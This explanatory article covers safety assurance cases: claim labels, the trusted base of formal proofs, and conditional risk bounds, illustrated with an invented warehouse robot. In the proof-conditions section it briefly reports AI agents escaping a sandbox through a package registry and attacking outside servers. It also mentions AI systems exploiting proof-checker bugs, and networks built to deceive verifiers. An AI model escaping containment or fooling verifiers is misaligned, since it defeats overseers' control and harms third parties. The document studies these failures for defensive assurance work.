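# Proved, conditional, validated and open claims in safety assurance cases

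## What an assurance case is and what the four labels mean

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. A robot maker or railway operator writes one to persuade a regulator, a customer or an auditor. The kind of support usually differs across the case. Some parts may rest on a mathematical proof, some on conditions that somebody has to maintain, and some on test results, while a few may have very little support yet. The labels *proved*, *conditional*, *validated* and *open* distinguish these kinds of support.

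### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system that the writer of the case wants the reader to accept. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses a fuller definition, in which a claim sets limits on the value of a property and on the uncertainty about that value. The international standard on assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), gives the example that a memory board has a failure rate below one in a thousand years.

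An argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence, or from smaller claims, to a larger claim. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) say that the higher claim in each step holds if its sub-claims and the assumptions attached to the step hold. An assumption is a condition that the argument takes as true. Assumptions often begin as ordinary claims. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a claim becomes an assumption when the writer asserts it without justification.

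Evidence is the body of facts at the bottom of an assurance case. In the standard, an item of evidence has four fields: the artefact (such as a test report), the scope in which it applies, its uncertainty, and its assumptions. Uncertainty here covers both the credibility of the source and the accuracy of the measurement.

The step from good evidence to a sensible claim can still be weak. ICO's *Annexe 5*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a developer who claims that a system is sufficiently robust. The argument is that training included adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the system fail, and the evidence is a record of this training. Even a flawless record establishes only that the training took place, not that it made the system robust enough.

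The standard's definition of an assurance case includes a sound argument, meaning one whose conclusion follows from its premises and whose premises are all true. But ISO/IEC/IEEE place no requirements on the quality of the contents, so a case can have every part in its proper place and still rest on poor evidence. The 2011 edition had the same limit, according to the scope text from BSI, the British standards body.

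Assurance cases are also unfinished for much of the time they exist. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through an example case for a company called RobotCorp, whose logic is not yet expected to be valid. At most, the draft could show that the top claim would follow if the assumptions were true, the side claims were satisfied, the known objections were dealt with and the evidence was good enough. Readers of such a draft need to know which of these conditions have yet to be met.

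Safety cases come from industries such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power. *The Open Safety Case Framework* (2024) describes two forms: a written report on the hazards of a site, and an argument that a particular system meets its safety goals in a defined environment. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) connects the move to structured arguments with two British disasters, the Clapham rail crash and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire, which killed 167 people in July 1988. According to this second-hand account, the safety documents were substandard, mainly because plain prose was ambiguous, so engineers turned to notations such as Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram. Adler and Klaes proposed assurance cases for autonomous machines because the tables of safety measures in existing standards did not cover machine-learned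 software. The strictest safety level in those standards allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands, while common classifiers err on between one input in ten and one in a thousand. Later work addressed frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) gave developers a pattern for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities, but did not cover the claim that the model is safe to deploy, all things considered. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) addressed the whole system in its social setting.

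### A warehouse robot

The robot and figures in this example are invented. A firm wants to run a wheeled robot in warehouse aisles where people also walk, and its safety case contains four claims.

| Name | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Speed claim | The robot's control model never commands more than 1.5 metres per second. | Proved |
| Stopping claim | The robot stops before it reaches a person, if the detector finds the person in time and floor friction is at least 0.4. | Conditional |
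| Detection claim | The detector finds a person in the robot's path. It did so in 3,000 of 3,000 trials. | Validated |
| New-site claim | The detector also finds people at a new site, where staff wear reflective clothing. | Open |

The control model is a mathematical description of the software that sets the robot's speed. The friction figure measures how well the wheels grip the floor, and it is lower when the floor is wet or dusty. All 3,000 trials used one test site, one version of the detector, and people in ordinary work clothes.

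### The four labels

A claim is *proved* when someone has derived it by a checked formal proof about a stated model, with no remaining premise about the outside world. The speed claim qualifies because it concerns only the model and the commands it outputs, not the motor, the wheels or the slope of the floor. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026), which reports 1,535 machine-checked theorems, likewise holds that a checked theorem about control does not verify even a simulated trajectory, let alone a real one.

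A proof may also cover only part of its subject. The results in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) come from exhaustive checks of models with 72 to 291 states. They cover the system's coordination and memory logic but not the parts that learn. The paper also states that some of its claims are measured rather than proved.

A claim is *conditional* when it is established only under named assumptions about the environment, the users or the implementation. The stopping claim is conditional on two assumptions, timely detection and a floor with enough grip (friction of at least 0.4).

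The stopping claim is conditional, even if engineers derived it mathematically from the two premises. Such a derivation proves the whole sentence, ifs included. But the firm wants to use the first half, "the robot stops before it reaches a person", and that half is only as well supported as the premises. The label belongs to the statement that the rest of the case relies on. Mathematicians face the same choice of wording. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) presents machine-checked proofs for nine conjectures that a language model settled, and each file opens with a list of what is proved unconditionally and what is proved from hypotheses. The researchers regard that boundary as part of the claim.

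The closest published parallel to the robot is in Adler and Klaes. They consider a component that reports whether a worker is in a certain area. Its top claim could be that the report is always correct if some assumptions hold. If the component uses an infrared camera, one assumption is that the worker's body heat is detectable through whatever the worker is wearing. No other component can make that true. Adler and Klaes suggest that the manufacturer could instead restrict what workers may wear so that the assumption holds.

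A claim is *validated* when tests support it on a named sample, version and set of conditions, and nothing stronger does. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) offers a sentence template for such claims, with slots for the test setting, the assumptions, what the testers did, how they measured, which tests they ran and how uncertain the result is. The detection claim would read roughly as follows: at the test site, with lighting and clothing as in the trials, a person stepped into the robot's path, the testers logged each detection, and this version of the detector found the person in all 3,000 trials, with some stated uncertainty about trials not run. Under this template, results support a claim about deployment only as far as the assumptions justify it.

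The label "validated" is also incomplete unless the writer states what was validated. *ETA* (2026), a robotics paper, distinguishes software that has an interface to a robot, single movements that work on the physical machine, and complete tasks that the real robot carries out. Success in simulation does not automatically establish any of the three. "Validated" could mean that single movements work or that the robot completes whole tasks, and the difference would matter a good deal to a buyer.

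A claim is *open* when nobody has established it, because the evidence is missing, contested or drawn from different conditions. The new-site claim is open for the last reason, since none of the 3,000 trials included reflective clothing. The detector may work well at the new site or fail badly, and *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, warns that "unresolved" does not mean "safe". A claim that evidence has shown to be false gets none of the four labels, because the firm can no longer ask anyone to accept it and has to withdraw or narrow it.

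The labels are not grades with *proved* at the top. *Recursive Reasoning Exploration* (2026), which sorts claims in mathematical research, rejects a single ordered scale of confidence because the kind of statement and the checks it has passed are separate questions. In practice, too, 3,000 successful detections may well be worth more to someone standing in the robot's aisle than a theorem about speed commands.

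### Scope

Every label holds within a scope, which is the system version, environment, population, period and kind of failure to which the claim applies. The detection claim applies to one detector version at one site, with people in ordinary work clothes, over the period of the trials. It covers failures to detect a person, but not false alarms, where the robot brakes when nobody is there.

The period a claim covers is easy to forget. The top claim in the RobotCorp case covers one instance of the system, and updates to it, for three months, after which the company would have to make the claim again.

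Changing a claim's scope can change its label even when the wording barely changes. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026), a record of work on ten mathematics problems, reports one statement that is proved when a certain number *n* is at most 4 but remains open for every larger *n*. Similarly, the detection claim and the new-site claim are both about whether the detector finds people, and differ only in the site and the clothing.

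Suppose the firm's brochure has only one line on the subject: "The robot is safe around people." *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* treats "the system is adequately safe" as too vague for evidence to support or refute directly, which is why writers of safety cases split it into sub-claims. Each sub-claim can go wrong in a different way, but the brochure leaves them all out, so nothing in it would stop people from doing the following. A technician fits a motor that overshoots its commands, and the robot exceeds 1.5 metres per second even though the proof about the control model is still correct. A cleaner mops the aisle, and friction drops below 0.4. An engineer installs a new version of the detector, but the 3,000 trials were run on the old one. A manager ships the robot to the site with the reflective jackets.

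AI developers' public statements often leave outsiders in a similar position. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and found that a reader could directly verify only 21% of them from the information released with them. The percentage is rough because the audit was a proof of concept with its own scoring scheme. A claim that outsiders cannot verify may still be true.

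### Two terms that mean something else elsewhere

In systems engineering, "validation" means establishing that a whole system meets its users' needs. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also applies the word to whole systems when it describes traditional engineering, where the safety justification largely settles once engineers have validated the system against fixed requirements. The label *validated* is much narrower, because it applies to one claim and refers to one body of tests. The warehouse robot could pass validation in the engineers' sense, because it carries the right boxes to the right shelves and the staff are content with it, while the claim about the new site stays open.

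"Proven in use" is the more misleading phrase, because it sounds like the strongest of the four labels. Engineers apply it to a component with a good operating record. ISO/IEC/IEEE count continued operation as a source of useful evidence, especially for claims about dependability, and expect the assurance case to change when that evidence comes in. But the record covers only particular sites, versions and periods. If the robot ran for two years at the first warehouse without touching anyone, the firm could use those years to support a *validated* claim about that warehouse, but not to call any claim *proved*.

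### Where the labels come from

The four labels are a practice that no known standard prescribes, and no earlier safety case is known to have used exactly these four as a fixed set. Formal notations have their own markers, such as the "needsSupport" tag for a claim without evidence in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019). *R-BED* uses a different set of four statuses: supported within bounds, refuted, unresolved and not applicable. Proofs and tests would both count as supported within bounds. *Recursive Reasoning Exploration* comes closer, with "proof recorded", "conditional derivation" and "open obligation", and it records who checked what separately from these labels.

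The nearest match to these four labels is in *A First Proof Sprint*. Its notes on the ten problems use "proved", "conditional", "validation" and "open", sometimes two of them for one problem. These words appear in running notes, though, alongside a separate code of letters and symbols. "Validation" there means checks on a mathematical argument, while in a safety case it would mean trials of a machine.

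## What a formal proof establishes and what it leaves to trust

A formal proof is a derivation in which every step follows from fixed rules that a computer can check. One such proof shows that the warehouse robot's control model never commands a speed above 1.5 metres per second. But the firm wanted a robot that does not hit people at speed, and a theorem about the model does not establish this on its own. The *trusted base* is everything that the proof does not check but that must be correct for the proof to apply to the running robot.

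### From the requirement to the machine

Suppose that in a simple control model the commanded speed starts at 0. In each cycle the software adds 0.1, unless the command is already 1.5. If the detector reports a person, the command drops to 0. The formal statement is that the command is at most 1.5 in every state the model can reach.

The robot may run for any number of cycles, so a proof cannot check the runs one at a time. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes the usual solution, which is to find an invariant, a property that holds at the start, still holds after every step and rules out a violation. Here, the invariant is that the command is a multiple of 0.1 between 0 and 1.5. It holds at the start because the command is 0. Every step preserves it because braking returns the command to 0, a command of 1.5 does not change, and any lower command is at most 1.4,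 so adding 0.1 gives at most 1.5. Therefore, the command never exceeds 1.5.

To prove a safety claim formally, an engineer would write the argument in the language of a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof. A compiler translates the control software into machine code, and a chip runs it. Anyone relying on the proof still has to trust that the engineer formalized the argument correctly and that the proof assistant, compiler and chip work as intended.

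| Link | Available check | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Informal requirement | People can discuss it | 1.5 metres per second is slow enough |
| Formal statement | People can compare it with the requirement | It expresses what the firm meant |
| Model | The proof covers every state of the model | The real software does nothing that the model cannot do |
| Proof | The proof assistant checks every step | Any premises that the proof takes for granted |
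| Proof checker | A second checker can repeat the work | The checker accepts only valid proofs, and its logic is consistent |
| Compiled code | A further proof can compare it with the source code | Without that proof, the compiler |
| Hardware | Engineers can test and inspect it | The chip and memory work as expected |

### How a proof assistant exposes unproved premises

Lean is a proof assistant that many mathematicians use, and a small program inside it, the kernel, makes the final check on whether a proof is valid. Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, explains how Lean handles gaps. A writer who cannot yet prove a step can type `sorry` in its place, and the file still compiles, with a warning. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list includes `sorryAx` if the theorem's proof, or any result it uses,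 contains a `sorry`. A reader can therefore check for gaps without searching thousands of lines.

Writers can also declare their own axioms, which they can use like theorems without proving them. StatLean, a statistics library that Coretto mentions, has forty-four, mostly standard results. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three axioms, which concern when two propositions are equal, how to pick an element from a non-empty collection, and how to treat related objects as equal.

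Coelho (2026), in *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4*, automated this check, so the build fails if any of 1,111 named results depends on an axiom other than those three. The check matters because the library depends on an outside package that still contains some `sorry`s, though none of the named results uses them. Similar tracking would help in a whole safety case, where the conclusion can depend on a weak premise through many intermediate claims.

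The axiom report leaves out hypotheses, the conditions written into the theorem. The kernel checks that the conclusion follows from them but does not check whether they are true or reasonable. Suppose an engineer defines a "slow robot" as a robot together with a guarantee that it never exceeds 1.5 metres per second, and then proves that slow robots never exceed 1.5 metres per second. Lean would accept the proof and the axiom report would show no problem, so an auditor who read only that report would not learn that the speed limit had been assumed.

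### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A proof can also be complete and free of suspicious premises but fail to solve the intended problem. One problem in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* concerned an equation with an adjustable number *a*. The researchers' version allowed *a* to be 0, but the equation imposes no condition at that value. The language model used this loophole to build a counterexample, and Lean accepted the proof. The researchers counted it as a failure because it refuted their wording and left the intended problem unsolved.

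Sometimes a theorem's hypotheses cannot all be true. Coelho's library contained a theorem that option prices in a step-by-step market model approach the standard Black–Scholes price as the number of steps grows. It assumed that, for every number of steps *n*, including *n* = 0, the market offers no risk-free profit. The length of each step is the total time divided by *n*, and Lean evaluates division by zero as zero, so the assumption fails at *n* = 0. The theorem therefore applied to no market. An earlier version of the paper had reported it as checked end to end.

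Coelho acknowledges that no axiom check could have caught this and that somebody had to read the statement. The repaired theorem starts at *n* = 1 and comes with a proof that its assumption holds for a wide range of interest rates and volatilities. In safety proofs generally, whoever proves "if A, then the robot stops" should also show that A can happen.

The name of a theorem can mislead readers too. One of Coretto's theorems is called `normal_mle_consistent`, after the maximum likelihood estimator for the normal distribution (the parameter values that make the observed data most probable). The theorem is about the formulas for the sample mean and sample variance, and the normal distribution does not appear in it. It is a classical fact that these formulas give the maximum likelihood estimator, but Coretto did not formalise it. Coretto also describes a more prominent dispute, over OpenAI's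 September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Critics argued that the theorem in the Lean file establishes less than the accompanying paper claims. The kernel cannot settle such a dispute, because the paper is not part of what it checks.

### Audits of how faithful the statements are

Because of these problems, some authors now record how closely each formal statement matches the claim it is supposed to express. Each of the 804 results in Coelho's library has one of four statuses.

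| Status | Meaning | Results |
|---|---|---|
| `full` | The Lean statement is the intended claim, derived from basic definitions | 766 |
| `library_wrapper` | The entry restates a theorem from an existing library | 18 |
| `reduced_core` | The entry proves less than the result it is named after | 20 |
| `placeholder` | No entry has this status any more | 0 |

The twenty `reduced_core` cases fall into four groups. Eleven build the textbook conclusion into a definition, like the "slow robot", so they derive nothing. Three prove the theorem by assuming, as a named hypothesis, the step that nobody has yet proved in the library. Four concern pricing formulas for unusual options, which Coelho proved in a special case or through a relation between two formulas. The last two prove only a special case of their theorem.

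In a safety case, the three results with a named hypothesis would be *conditional*, and the special cases would be *proved* with a narrower scope. The eleven would have to be *open*, since nobody has established their conclusions. Giving all twenty the same status hides these differences, although each entry has a published note on what it leaves out.

Coelho assigned the statuses to his own library, and the paper's record of corrections suggests that this is hard to do well. The previous version described `reduced_core` as holding "under an added hypothesis or with an axiomatized sub-step", which made the eleven empty cases sound much better than they were. Automatic tests now block some mistakes, such as a `full` entry that assumes its conclusion through a definition, but a reviewer still has to compare the prose with the theorems.

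Coretto formalised five classical statistical arguments in Lean and checked each condition the formal versions needed against the published source. Of the 35 conditions, 22 were explicit in the sources and 9 were implicit. Three arose only from the way Lean encodes mathematics, and one had no identifiable basis in the sources.

That problem came from the familiar phrase "by the law of large numbers". Under the law, an average converges at each fixed parameter value, but the textbook argument applied it at a value that changes with the data. That step can fail, as a simple example shows. Let the *n*th function equal 1 at 1/*n* and 0 everywhere else. At any fixed point, the values eventually become 0 and stay there, but the *n*th function evaluated at 1/*n* is always 1. Statisticians have long known how to repair the argument, so no theorem was in doubt. The five arguments were also hand-picked,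 so the counts are weak evidence about statistics as a whole.

The study of machine-solved conjectures has a similar audit. The researchers produced thirteen Lean certificates, which are files containing a theorem and its checked proof. Four are essentially unconditional, but none of these is among the nine solutions to open conjectures that the study counts as successes. Two rely on a loophole in the problem's wording, and the other two concern problems that had been settled before the model gave its forecasts.

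The abstract of *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* mentions assumed geometric inputs for "a couple of questions", but the appendix lists hypotheses for eight of the nine successes. In the ninth, some standard formulas enter as definitions. Many of the hypotheses are known results not yet in Mathlib, Lean's main library, so mathematicians may be comfortable with them. But they are still premises, and a reader who sees only "formalised in Lean" would not know about them. *A First Proof Sprint* has the same issue on a smaller scale. It lists one problem as mathematically closed with its checks complete, but the result depends on a theorem that the proof only cites.

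Two language models also checked the formal statements. One translated each Lean statement back into English, and the other compared the translation with the original claim. On an earlier draft, this exposed a theorem that had lost part of its conclusion. All thirteen final files passed, including the two that exploit loopholes, presumably because the mistake was already in the English version. This kind of comparison can catch translation errors but not a badly stated requirement.

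### Four conditions on any proof of safety

Kang and Kim approach the trusted base from a security incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kang and Kim ask what a proof that the sandbox was safe would have guaranteed. They conclude that a proof guarantees the safety of the deployed system only under four conditions:

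1. The verifier is sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs.
2. The mathematical theory is consistent, meaning that it does not prove contradictions.
3. The mathematical definitions are adequate, so that "safe" in the formal statement means what people mean by it.
4. The schema is adequate. The schema is the link between the symbols in the model and the things in the deployed system.

Consistency is enough for the second condition because a safety statement has the form "no input ever leads to a violation, however long the program runs." If a theory proved such a statement and it was false, some input would cause a violation after a finite number of steps. The theory is strong enough to prove the outcome of any finite computation, so it would also prove that the violation happens, and would therefore be inconsistent. Gödel proved that no consistent theory of this strength can prove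 its own consistency. But the same theory is used for thousands of proofs, and logicians have studied such theories for a century, so its consistency is probably the assumption a robot maker needs to worry about least.

The soundness of the verifier is a more practical concern. Lean's release of 28 July 2026 fixed a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one (Lean, 2026). An independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug, but it had a different one, and a single proof could exploit both. A release on 14 September fixed three more soundness problems, found when AI systems attacked the kernel in tests (Lean, 2026). An engineer writing an honest proof is unlikely to trigger such bugs by accident. The risk is greater when the proof comes from a supplier who is paid for it, or from an AI system trained with rewards for getting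 proofs accepted. A second checker reduces the risk in these cases but does not eliminate it.

The weak point in the sandbox was the schema. The agents escaped through a package registry, a service for downloading software. According to Kang and Kim, the sandbox tests treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the deployed registry could also be made to send requests to other servers. Even a valid proof about that schema would not have prevented the escape.

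Kang and Kim use a strict notion of assurance, in which a statement without a proof has no assurance. Safety engineers do not have to accept this notion, since they give tests some weight, but the four conditions apply whether or not they accept it.

### The seL4 operating-system kernel

An operating-system kernel is the core program that controls the hardware and keeps applications apart. It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. The seL4 kernel is small, with about 10,000 lines of verified code, and is probably the best example of a trusted base written out in full.

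The seL4 project reports a proof of functional correctness for every verified configuration, meaning that the C source code behaves exactly as the specification says. Some configurations have further proofs. One shows that the machine code does what the C code does, which removes the need to trust the compiler. Others show that an application cannot change data or learn other applications' information without permission, and cannot block other applications from their resources. The project also reports proofs that a system starts up with the intended access rights. A buyer therefore has to ask which configuration a given proof covers.

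The project publishes its assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines of hand-written low-level code on Arm processors, and a similar amount on others, are correct.
- **Hardware.** The processor works as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions.
- **Hardware management.** The kernel handles caches and address translation correctly.
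- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines load the kernel and bring it into a valid initial state.
- **Virtual memory.** The developers identified every condition under which the kernel's own use of memory behaves normally. They proved these conditions, but the proof assistant did not force them to make the list complete.
- **Direct memory access.** Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or well behaved.
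- **Side channels.** For the confidentiality proof, the hardware model includes every route by which information could leak.

The result also depends on the logic being consistent and on the proof assistant having checked this proof correctly. The developers consider these two assumptions much less likely to cause problems than the ones in the list.

The assumption about side channels is known to be false. An application may learn something from how long an operation takes, and the model leaves timing out. The confidentiality theorem remains correct, but "secrets do not leak" holds only for the channels in the model. A safety case that quoted the theorem without this limit would overstate what was proved.

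seL4 also reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was completed in 2009. Over the same period, developers did find small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. This is the project's own account of its record, but it fits what the proofs would predict. It also suggests where to spend the testing budget. In a safety case, the claim about the C code would be *proved*, while "this device keeps its applications apart" would be *conditional* on the assumptions above.

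### Bugs in verified distributed systems

The seL4 record comes from the system's own developers. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three distributed systems that others had built and verified with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system is software that runs on several computers at once, for example to keep copies of the same data. The systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, were research prototypes of between 20,000 and 54,000 lines.

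The researchers read the source code and specifications and listed assumptions that might be wrong. They then tested the systems with faulty network traffic and file operations, and checked whether bugs found in one system, or in unverified systems, also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and operating system | 11 | Verdi's server expected a whole request to arrive in one read, and crashed when only part of it did |
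| Verification tools | 3 | An operating-system signal could cause IronFleet's tools to pass incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that each request takes effect exactly once |

The team spent more than eight months looking, but none of the bugs it found was in the distributed protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. Protocols are hard to get right, and the team found many protocol bugs in the records of mature unverified systems, so the proofs seem to have worked very well on the part they covered.

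The bugs arose where the proved code met the unproved parts it relied on. In Chapar, the algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could overwrite a newer value with an old one, so that a user saw the reply to a request but not the request. Fonseca and colleagues note that such interface code typically runs to only a few hundred lines, a tiny share of everything the proofs rely on. Their testing tool for this code detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

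The 2017 study is almost a decade old, covers a small sample of three prototypes and 16 bugs, and leaves out bugs in the operating system, the core verifier and the hardware. Later work has addressed the gap between model and code in widely used software. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) describes models of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers. The models keep the important parts close to the code and describe the rest in less detail, which keeps the number of states small enough for a computer to search. The search found six severe bugs, and ZooKeeper has adopted the fixes. This shows that the distance between model and code can be reduced, but it does not update the 2017 counts, because ZooKeeper, unlike the three prototypes, had no such proof.

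### Proofs in exact arithmetic

The warehouse robot's proof has a flaw of this kind. Its model uses exact numbers, but computers normally use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits and cannot represent 0.1 exactly. In the common 64-bit format, adding 0.1 to 0 fifteen times gives 1.5000000000000002. The software stops accelerating only when the command equals exactly 1.5, so it keeps adding 0.1 and the command rises past 1.5, even though the theorem about the model is still correct.

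Neural networks have the same problem on a larger scale. A robustness proof for an image classifier shows that every image sufficiently close to a given one receives the same label. The network scores each label and picks the one with the highest score, so a verifier has to show that the right label scores highest for every image in the region. If its lead is very small in exact arithmetic, rounding errors from thousands of additions and multiplications can give another label the highest score.

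Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point error in neural network verification. They searched for inputs where the verifier's guarantee barely held, and found images that the network misclassified despite this guarantee. They also built networks for which another verifier gave wrong results.

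More careful arithmetic in the verifier helps little, because the network's output also depends on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating point, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but it gives 1 if the subtraction is done first. Different chips and software libraries may add the same numbers in different orders, so one network can produce different scores on two machines.

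Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish a correct bound on a network's exact output from a correct bound on what the deployed network computes. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. The experiment does not show how often an ordinary network would fail in this way, because these networks were designed to deceive, but the risk matters to a buyer who receives a network from an untrusted supplier.

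A verifier can allow for rounding by requiring the correct label's score to exceed every other label's score by more than the largest error rounding could cause. To calculate that error, the engineers need to know the deployed system's number format and the orders in which it might carry out the additions. If the robot's detector came with a robustness proof, the firm would have to record the chip and software library along with the detector version, and check the proof again whenever the chip or library changed.

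## Claims that hold only under stated conditions

The proof about the warehouse robot's speed commands leaves the floor, the brakes and the detector in its trusted base. An engineer can write assumptions about them into the claim as conditions, giving it the form "if A, then no H", where A is everything the argument assumes and H is the harm. In the robot's stopping claim, H is the robot reaching a person while still moving. A is that the detector finds the person in time and floor friction is at least 0.4.

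### A bound on the probability of harm

Suppose the conditional claim is true, and consider one occasion when a person steps into the robot's path. A either holds on that occasion or fails, so

P(H) = P(H and A) + P(H and not A).

The claim rules out harm whenever A holds, which makes the first term zero. The second term cannot be larger than P(not A), because it counts only occasions when A fails. Therefore

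P(H) ≤ P(not A).

Even after the claim is proved, a collision can still happen if the assumptions about the floor and detectors (A) are false, so assessing the risk requires knowing how often they fail. If nobody knows, the only safe value for P(not A) is 1, and the upper bound on the probability of harm is then also 1.

When A consists of several conditions, it fails if any of them fails. P(not A) is then at most the sum of their failure probabilities, even if the failures are related. If the detector is late in 1 of every 1,000 encounters and the floor is too slippery in 20 (both figures are invented), at most 21 of every 1,000 encounters can end in harm. The true number is probably much lower, since a robot on a slippery floor often has plenty of room to stop.

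These probabilities have to refer to encounters with people, not to time or floor area. An aisle might be wet for 1% of the working day, but if the robot mostly meets people while the cleaners are mopping, a much larger share of its encounters will happen on a wet floor.

### The robot's stopping distance

The words "in time" are too vague for a calculation, so suppose the detector has to report a person at least 0.8 metres ahead. After the report, the robot keeps moving at full speed until its brakes respond, and then it slows down. The stopping distance is

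d = vt + v² / (2μg),

where v is the speed, t is the reaction time, μ is the friction and g is 9.81 metres per second squared, the acceleration due to gravity. At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and friction of 0.4, the robot travels 0.45 metres before braking and about 0.29 metres while braking. The total is 0.74 metres, which leaves 6 centimetres to spare.

With friction of 0.2, the braking distance doubles to 0.57 metres and the total rises to 1.02 metres. The robot is still moving at about 0.9 metres per second when it reaches the person. The formula and the conditional claim are both still correct, but the claim's condition is not met on this floor, so it gives no assurance that people there are safe.

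The calculation also depends on conditions that the original wording left out, all of which belong in A. At 1.6 metres per second the robot needs 0.81 metres to stop, so its actual speed matters as well as the speed the software commands. A reaction time of 0.4 seconds would bring the total to 0.89 metres. The formula also assumes a level floor and brakes strong enough to use all the available grip.

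### What makes a condition usable

A condition helps a safety case only if somebody can tell whether it holds and can act when it does not. The table shows three of the robot's conditions rewritten to meet both requirements.

| Vague condition | Usable condition | Owner | Check in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The floor is in good order | Friction is at least 0.4 in every aisle the robot uses | Warehouse manager | Friction test after each cleaning |
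| The detector finds people in time | The detector reports a person at least 0.8 metres ahead | Detector supplier | Weekly trial with a dummy |
| The robot reacts quickly | Braking starts within 0.3 seconds of the report | Robot maker | The robot logs the delay at every stop |

The owner must be able to keep the condition true and must know that the safety case depends on it. A cleaner who doesn't know about the 0.4 limit will mop whenever the floor is dirty. Some conditions have no plausible owner. For example, nobody can promise that people will never step out from behind a shelf half a metre in front of the robot. In that case the firm should change the design, for example by limiting the robot to 1.1 metres per second near the ends of shelves so that it stops within 0.48 metres.

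The conditions must also be consistent with one another, because any statement can be proved from contradictory premises. Suppose the detector team assumes that the aisle lights are on at 1 a.m., while another team's battery calculation assumes that they are off. If the lights are on, then "the lights are on or the robot never hits anyone" is true. But the other team assumes the lights are off, so it follows that the robot never hits anyone. The same two steps would also prove that it hits everyone.

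If A can never hold, P(not A) is 1, and the bound places no limit on P(H), so the theorem is worth little. Coelho's option-pricing theorem, whose assumption failed for every market, had this defect. The defect is easy to miss in a large safety case, because different teams write the conditions and perhaps nobody reads them side by side. A good safeguard is to describe one real situation, such as a particular night shift, in which every condition held at once. This shows that the conditions don't contradict each other, but not how often they hold.

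### Handing a condition to another component

Engineers often meet one component's condition by making it a requirement on another component, which is called assume–guarantee reasoning. For example, a robot's braking system is guaranteed to stop the robot before it reaches a person if the detector reports the person at 0.8 metres and the friction coefficient is at least 0.4. The detector is guaranteed to report a person at 0.8 metres if the lighting is adequate and the person is wearing ordinary work clothes. Together, these guarantees mean that the robot stops in time if the friction, lighting and clothing are as assumed.

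The combined claim no longer includes the condition about the report, because the detector's guarantee now covers it. But the claim now depends on the detector's own conditions, and the guarantee is only as good as the trials behind it. The guarantee must also exactly match the condition it replaces. If the supplier guarantees reports at 0.7 metres, the robot will stop 4 centimetres too late even if both teams meet their specifications.

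The reasoning can also be circular. Suppose the controller keeps to the speed limit as long as the detector's data arrive on time, and the data arrive on time as long as the robot keeps to the speed limit. Both statements are true even of a speeding robot with late data, so together they do not establish that either component works. Engineers can remove the circularity by showing that both guarantees hold at the start, and that each holds in the next cycle if the other has held so far. The proof of the limit on speed commands used the same kind of step-by-step argument.

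### Monitoring a condition

Some conditions, such as friction, can change between inspections, so the firm could fit a monitor that estimates friction as the robot drives and lowers the speed limit to 1.2 metres per second when the floor is slippery. At that speed, with a friction coefficient of 0.2, the robot stops in 0.73 metres.

If the lower speed always prevents harm, a slippery floor can lead to a collision only when the monitor fails to react in time. Let *d* be the share of slippery-floor encounters in which it does react in time. The floor's contribution to the bound then falls from P(not A) to P(not A) × (1 − *d*). If 20 in 1,000 encounters involve a slippery floor (an invented figure) and *d* is 95%, the contribution falls from 20 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000.

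The 95% is itself a claim that needs evidence, normally from tests. If the engineers used only water to make the floor slippery, they have not measured how well the monitor detects dust. A monitor that infers grip from slipping wheels may detect the problem only during the emergency stop, and the tests should count such a late warning as a miss.

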